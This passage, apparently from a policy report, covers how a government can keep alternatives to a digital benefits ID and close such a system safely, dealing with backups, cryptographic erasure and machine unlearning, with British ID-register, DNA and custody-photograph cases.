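Testers matter because an alternative can exist officially but be unavailable in practice. If the ministry sends testers to 50 of its 200 relying parties and 35 serve them properly, the share of all 200 that would do so is probably between about 60 and 80 per cent. Counting the people who choose the alternative is a poor substitute for this test, since a low number could mean either that the ID is good or that nobody can find the paper form.

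### Commitments that preserve an exit

Australia's *Digital ID Act 2024* requires government services that take part in the national scheme to offer an alternative that is not "substantially less favourable". ACCC's *Voluntariness Obligation in the Australian Government Digital ID System* (2025), guidance from the regulator, explains that an agency would break this rule if people without the ID could view their records but not change them. Federal bodies cannot get an exemption, and the regulator thinks a state housing agency would be unlikely to get one. The rule has an exception for people acting professionally for another organisation, such as an accountant who files a company's tax return. A surcharge like India's would be hard to defend under the Australian rule, and so would Malaysia's guest mode if drivers had no other option.

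Keeping the alternative open also costs money. Suppose the paper route costs the ministry 2 million dollars a year. That is 2 dollars per user with a million users, but 100 dollars per user with 20,000, which looks like waste. The route's main value, however, is as insurance. If 3 million people depend on weekly payments, and an ID failure would harm each of them by 20 dollars a week, a four-week failure would cost 240 million dollars. A paper route that prevented this harm would pay for itself if the chance of such a failure were above about 0.8 per cent a year. The ministry should set the budget in advance, for a fixed number of years, so that falling use does not trigger a cut.

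To be able to change vendors, the ministry needs a contract that requires the vendor to export all records in published formats for an agreed fee and to help the next supplier. International standards exist for exchanging fingerprint and face images, but a ministry that plans to delete its images to protect people should accept before signing that it will probably have to enroll everyone again if it changes vendors.

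A law can set an expiry date on the authority to run the system. The US Congress did this with Section 702, a foreign surveillance power it created in 2008 and renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines forced debates and some amendments but did not end the programme. Expiry would be even less likely to end the benefits ID if there were no paper alternative, because members of parliament would have to renew the law or stop everyone's payments.

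The ministry can test all this by rehearsing a shutdown. It could switch off the ID in one district for a payment week, with caseworkers standing by, and record who gets paid and when. Like a pilot, the rehearsal needs a stopping rule. Rehearsing will cost money and annoy people, but a failure in one district with a week's notice is much easier to repair than a national failure with no notice.

### Closing a system in the right order

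If the ministry does decide to close the benefits ID, it can harm people by taking sound steps in the wrong order, for example by deleting the register before everyone has another way to claim.

1. The ministry stops enrolment, so that the problem stops growing, and opens another route for new claimants the same day.
2. It moves existing users. It pays each person at least once by the new route before cancelling her credential, and treats silence as a reason to visit, since the people who do not answer letters include the sickest.
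3. It tells all 200 relying parties when the ID will stop working, what to accept instead and which data to delete, and chases those that do not confirm.
4. It gives people the papers they need for appeals and sets aside evidence that courts have asked for, with a deletion date. Then it deletes the live database, the backups, and the copies held by vendors and on test machines.
5. It cancels the remaining credentials, has relying parties stop trusting its public keys, and destroys its own secret keys. A thief who found a signing key could otherwise forge IDs that forgotten readers still accept.
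6. It deletes or retrains the models that learned from the data.
7. An independent auditor checks the work and publishes the result, including what the ministry could not remove, such as entries on a ledger.

Backups make deletion harder because they are meant to preserve records even if they are deleted from the register. If a ministry keeps monthly tapes for seven years, a record it deletes today could stay on old tapes for up to seven more years. Restoring one of those tapes after a crash would put the record back in the register, so staff need a list of deleted record numbers to repeat the deletions. Britain's data protection regulator accepts that an organisation may be unable to overwrite a backup at once, but expects it to put the data "beyond use" in the meantime.

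Destroying the key, as in an emergency, also works for backups that the ministry encrypted from the start. NIST recognises this method, called cryptographic erasure, in its guidance on wiping storage. It fails if anyone kept a copy of the key, or if staff wrote data to the disk before they turned encryption on. Because encryption becomes easier to break over time, the ministry should still destroy the tapes when it can get hold of them.

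Erasure is hard to confirm. The requester in *Certification process for software-based data erasure*, a freedom of information request published by The National Archives, pointed out that a certificate can show that somebody ran an erasure process without showing that the data is irrecoverable. An auditor can check by trying to read a random sample of the wiped drives. If 5 per cent of 600 drives were still readable, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. The auditor also has to compare serial numbers with purchase records, because nobody can test a drive that is missing from the list. To look for outside copies, the ministry can add a few invented people to the register while it is running and watch for their names elsewhere.

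### Data that survives in trained models

Deleting the files a model learned from does not change the model. Suppose a simple model predicts a household's income by averaging four files showing 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 dollars, and stores only the average, 40,000. If the ministry deletes the fourth file, the model still predicts 40,000. An engineer who knows the deleted figure can remove its effect exactly, at least when the model is an average: (4 × 40,000 − 100,000)/3 = 20,000.

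Neural networks allow no such subtraction. Training changes the model's weights, *w*, a little at a time:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the example used at step *t*, *L* measures the model's error on it, ∇*L* gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The change at each step depends on the weights left by the earlier steps. Without one woman's file, every later step would have been slightly different, and nobody can work out the total difference without repeating the training.

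Deleting the photographs used to train a face-recognition model does not guarantee that the model is anonymous. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that an attacker with access to a simple face-recognition model could reconstruct recognisable pictures of people in its training data. Larger data sets usually make this harder.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). Engineers split the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To remove one person, they retrain one of the 20 models. But if 100 people scattered at random across the parts ask to be removed, the chance that a given part contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the engineers will almost certainly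 have to retrain nearly all the models. They also have to choose this design before training.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, and they can hide information without removing it. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), tested language models that were supposed to have forgotten certain texts. With methods designed to keep the models useful, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge on average. That rose to 83 per cent after the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Other work presented in 2025 recovered supposedly forgotten material by briefly training models on loosely related text. These experiments used language models, so the percentages do not carry over to face matchers, but the results show that a model can pass a test for forgetting and still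 hold the data. As of 2026, the dependable remedies are still retraining without the data and deleting the model.

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required this of Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The European Data Protection Board stated in December 2024 that authorities may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data, if erasure is proportionate and lesser measures would not be enough.

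A ministry that is closing its system no longer needs its model, so it can delete the model, which is easier than unlearning. But the vendor may have used the ministry's face images to improve a product it sells to 20 other governments, and the ministry has little chance of getting that product withdrawn. In the first contract, the ministry can forbid such training and require the vendor to list every model that has used its data.

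### Britain's National Identity Register

Britain closed its National Identity Register quickly and thoroughly. A 2006 law had created the register to hold citizens' fingerprints, photographs and personal details, and the coalition that took office in 2010 had promised to scrap it. The repealing act became law on 21 December 2010. *Repeal of Identity Cards Act 2006* gave the minister two months to destroy all the information in the register, and the *Identity Documents Act 2010* (2010) also required a letter to every cardholder.

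The ID cards stopped being valid on 22 January 2011. On 10 February, a minister shredded the last of about 500 hard drives, according to *National identity register destroyed as government consigns ID card scheme to history*, a government press release. The drives and about 100 backup tapes had held the details of 15,000 people. Contractors wiped the equipment magnetically before shredding it and planned to burn the remains.

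Ending or changing suppliers' contracts cost far more than destroying the ID card scheme's storage. The contractor's fee for the destruction was £17,893, the Home Office disclosed in reply to a freedom of information request. Green (2011), in *Cancellation of the ID card scheme*, put the whole cost of decommissioning and secure destruction at £375,000, and the contract costs at £2.253 million. The total of about £2.6 million was roughly £175 for each person on the register, and 86 per cent of it went on contracts. The government expected to save £86 million over four years after one-off costs, and it stopped £835 million of investment planned up to 2019. Cardholders got no refund, according to ITPro's *Government crushes ID card database*.

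Green told border agencies about the cancellation and gave Parliament the contractors' certificates of destruction. Those certificates are useful evidence, but they came from firms the government had hired to do the job.

The closure was also narrower than ministers' speeches about liberty suggested. The *Identity Documents Act 2010* re-enacted powers to check information supplied with passport applications. According to the *National Biometric Identity Service agreement*, the register's biometric contract was meant to serve the passport service, the border agency and the Foreign Office. SecureIDNews' *UK immigration minister destroys remaining identity hard drives* (2011) reported that the minister who shredded the drives still supported biometric residence permits for foreigners. Voters escaped the register, but fingerprinting continued for foreigners who needed permits, most of whom could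 not vote.

### DNA profiles and custody photographs

The register was small and new, so we can learn little from it about closing a large, useful system. British police records are a better test, because police deleted one kind of biometric record about innocent people and kept another.

In *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, decided in December 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people without a conviction indefinitely violated their right to private life. The case concerned police records of an 11-year-old boy acquitted of attempted robbery and a man whose case prosecutors had dropped. Parliament responded with the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, which sets retention rules by type of case and created an independent commissioner. By the time the rules took effect in October 2013, the authorities had deleted about 1.77 million DNA profiles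 and 1.67 million fingerprint records, and destroyed 7.75 million DNA samples.

Even then, copies were a problem. Ministers had told Parliament in 2011 that laboratories stored many people's results together in batches and could not remove one person's. The laboratories would keep the batches without names.

In June 2012 the High Court ruled that London's police were unlawfully keeping custody photographs of people who had never been charged or convicted. It gave them a period "measured in months, not years" to change the policy. The government did not publish a review until 2017, when the national police database held more than 19 million custody images, most of them searchable by face-recognition software. The review let people without convictions ask for deletion, with a presumption that police would agree, but few people knew they could ask. In a report published in December 2024, the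 biometrics commissioner found that forces were still keeping and using photographs of people they had arrested but never charged.

| | Identity register | DNA profiles | Custody photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the records | One government service | One national database, with copies in laboratories | Dozens of police forces and a national database |
| Legal duty to delete | All data within two months | By type of case, with time limits | Policy only, mostly on request |
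| How staff knew what to delete | Everything had to go | The police computer linked profiles to case outcomes | Most systems had no such link |
| Result | Destroyed in under two months | About 1.77 million deleted | Many remain after more than 12 years |

Two features of the design probably help explain the difference. Police could find innocent people's DNA profiles by computer, whereas ministers told Parliament in 2018 that staff would have to sort custody photographs by hand. The DNA rules also made the state responsible for deletion, while the photograph policy left it to the people pictured to seek it. Size is not the reason, since the police deleted well over a million DNA profiles.

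Political pressure also favoured deleting the identity register and the DNA profiles, but not the custody photographs. Both coalition parties had campaigned against the register and the retention of innocent people's DNA, and the European ruling bound the government. No comparable campaign formed around custody photographs, which police had taken for more than a century. Face recognition also made old photographs more useful every year, which gave the police more reason to keep them. Three cases from one country can't show how much each factor contributed, and the political will to delete the DNA profiles may also explain why somebody paid for the computer work.

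A deployer can make deletion easy, even though it cannot ensure that a future government will want it. The benefits ID could store with each photograph the reason for keeping it and the event that ends that reason, such as a closed claim or a successful appeal. Software could then delete the photograph when that event occurs, unless an official gives a written reason to keep it.
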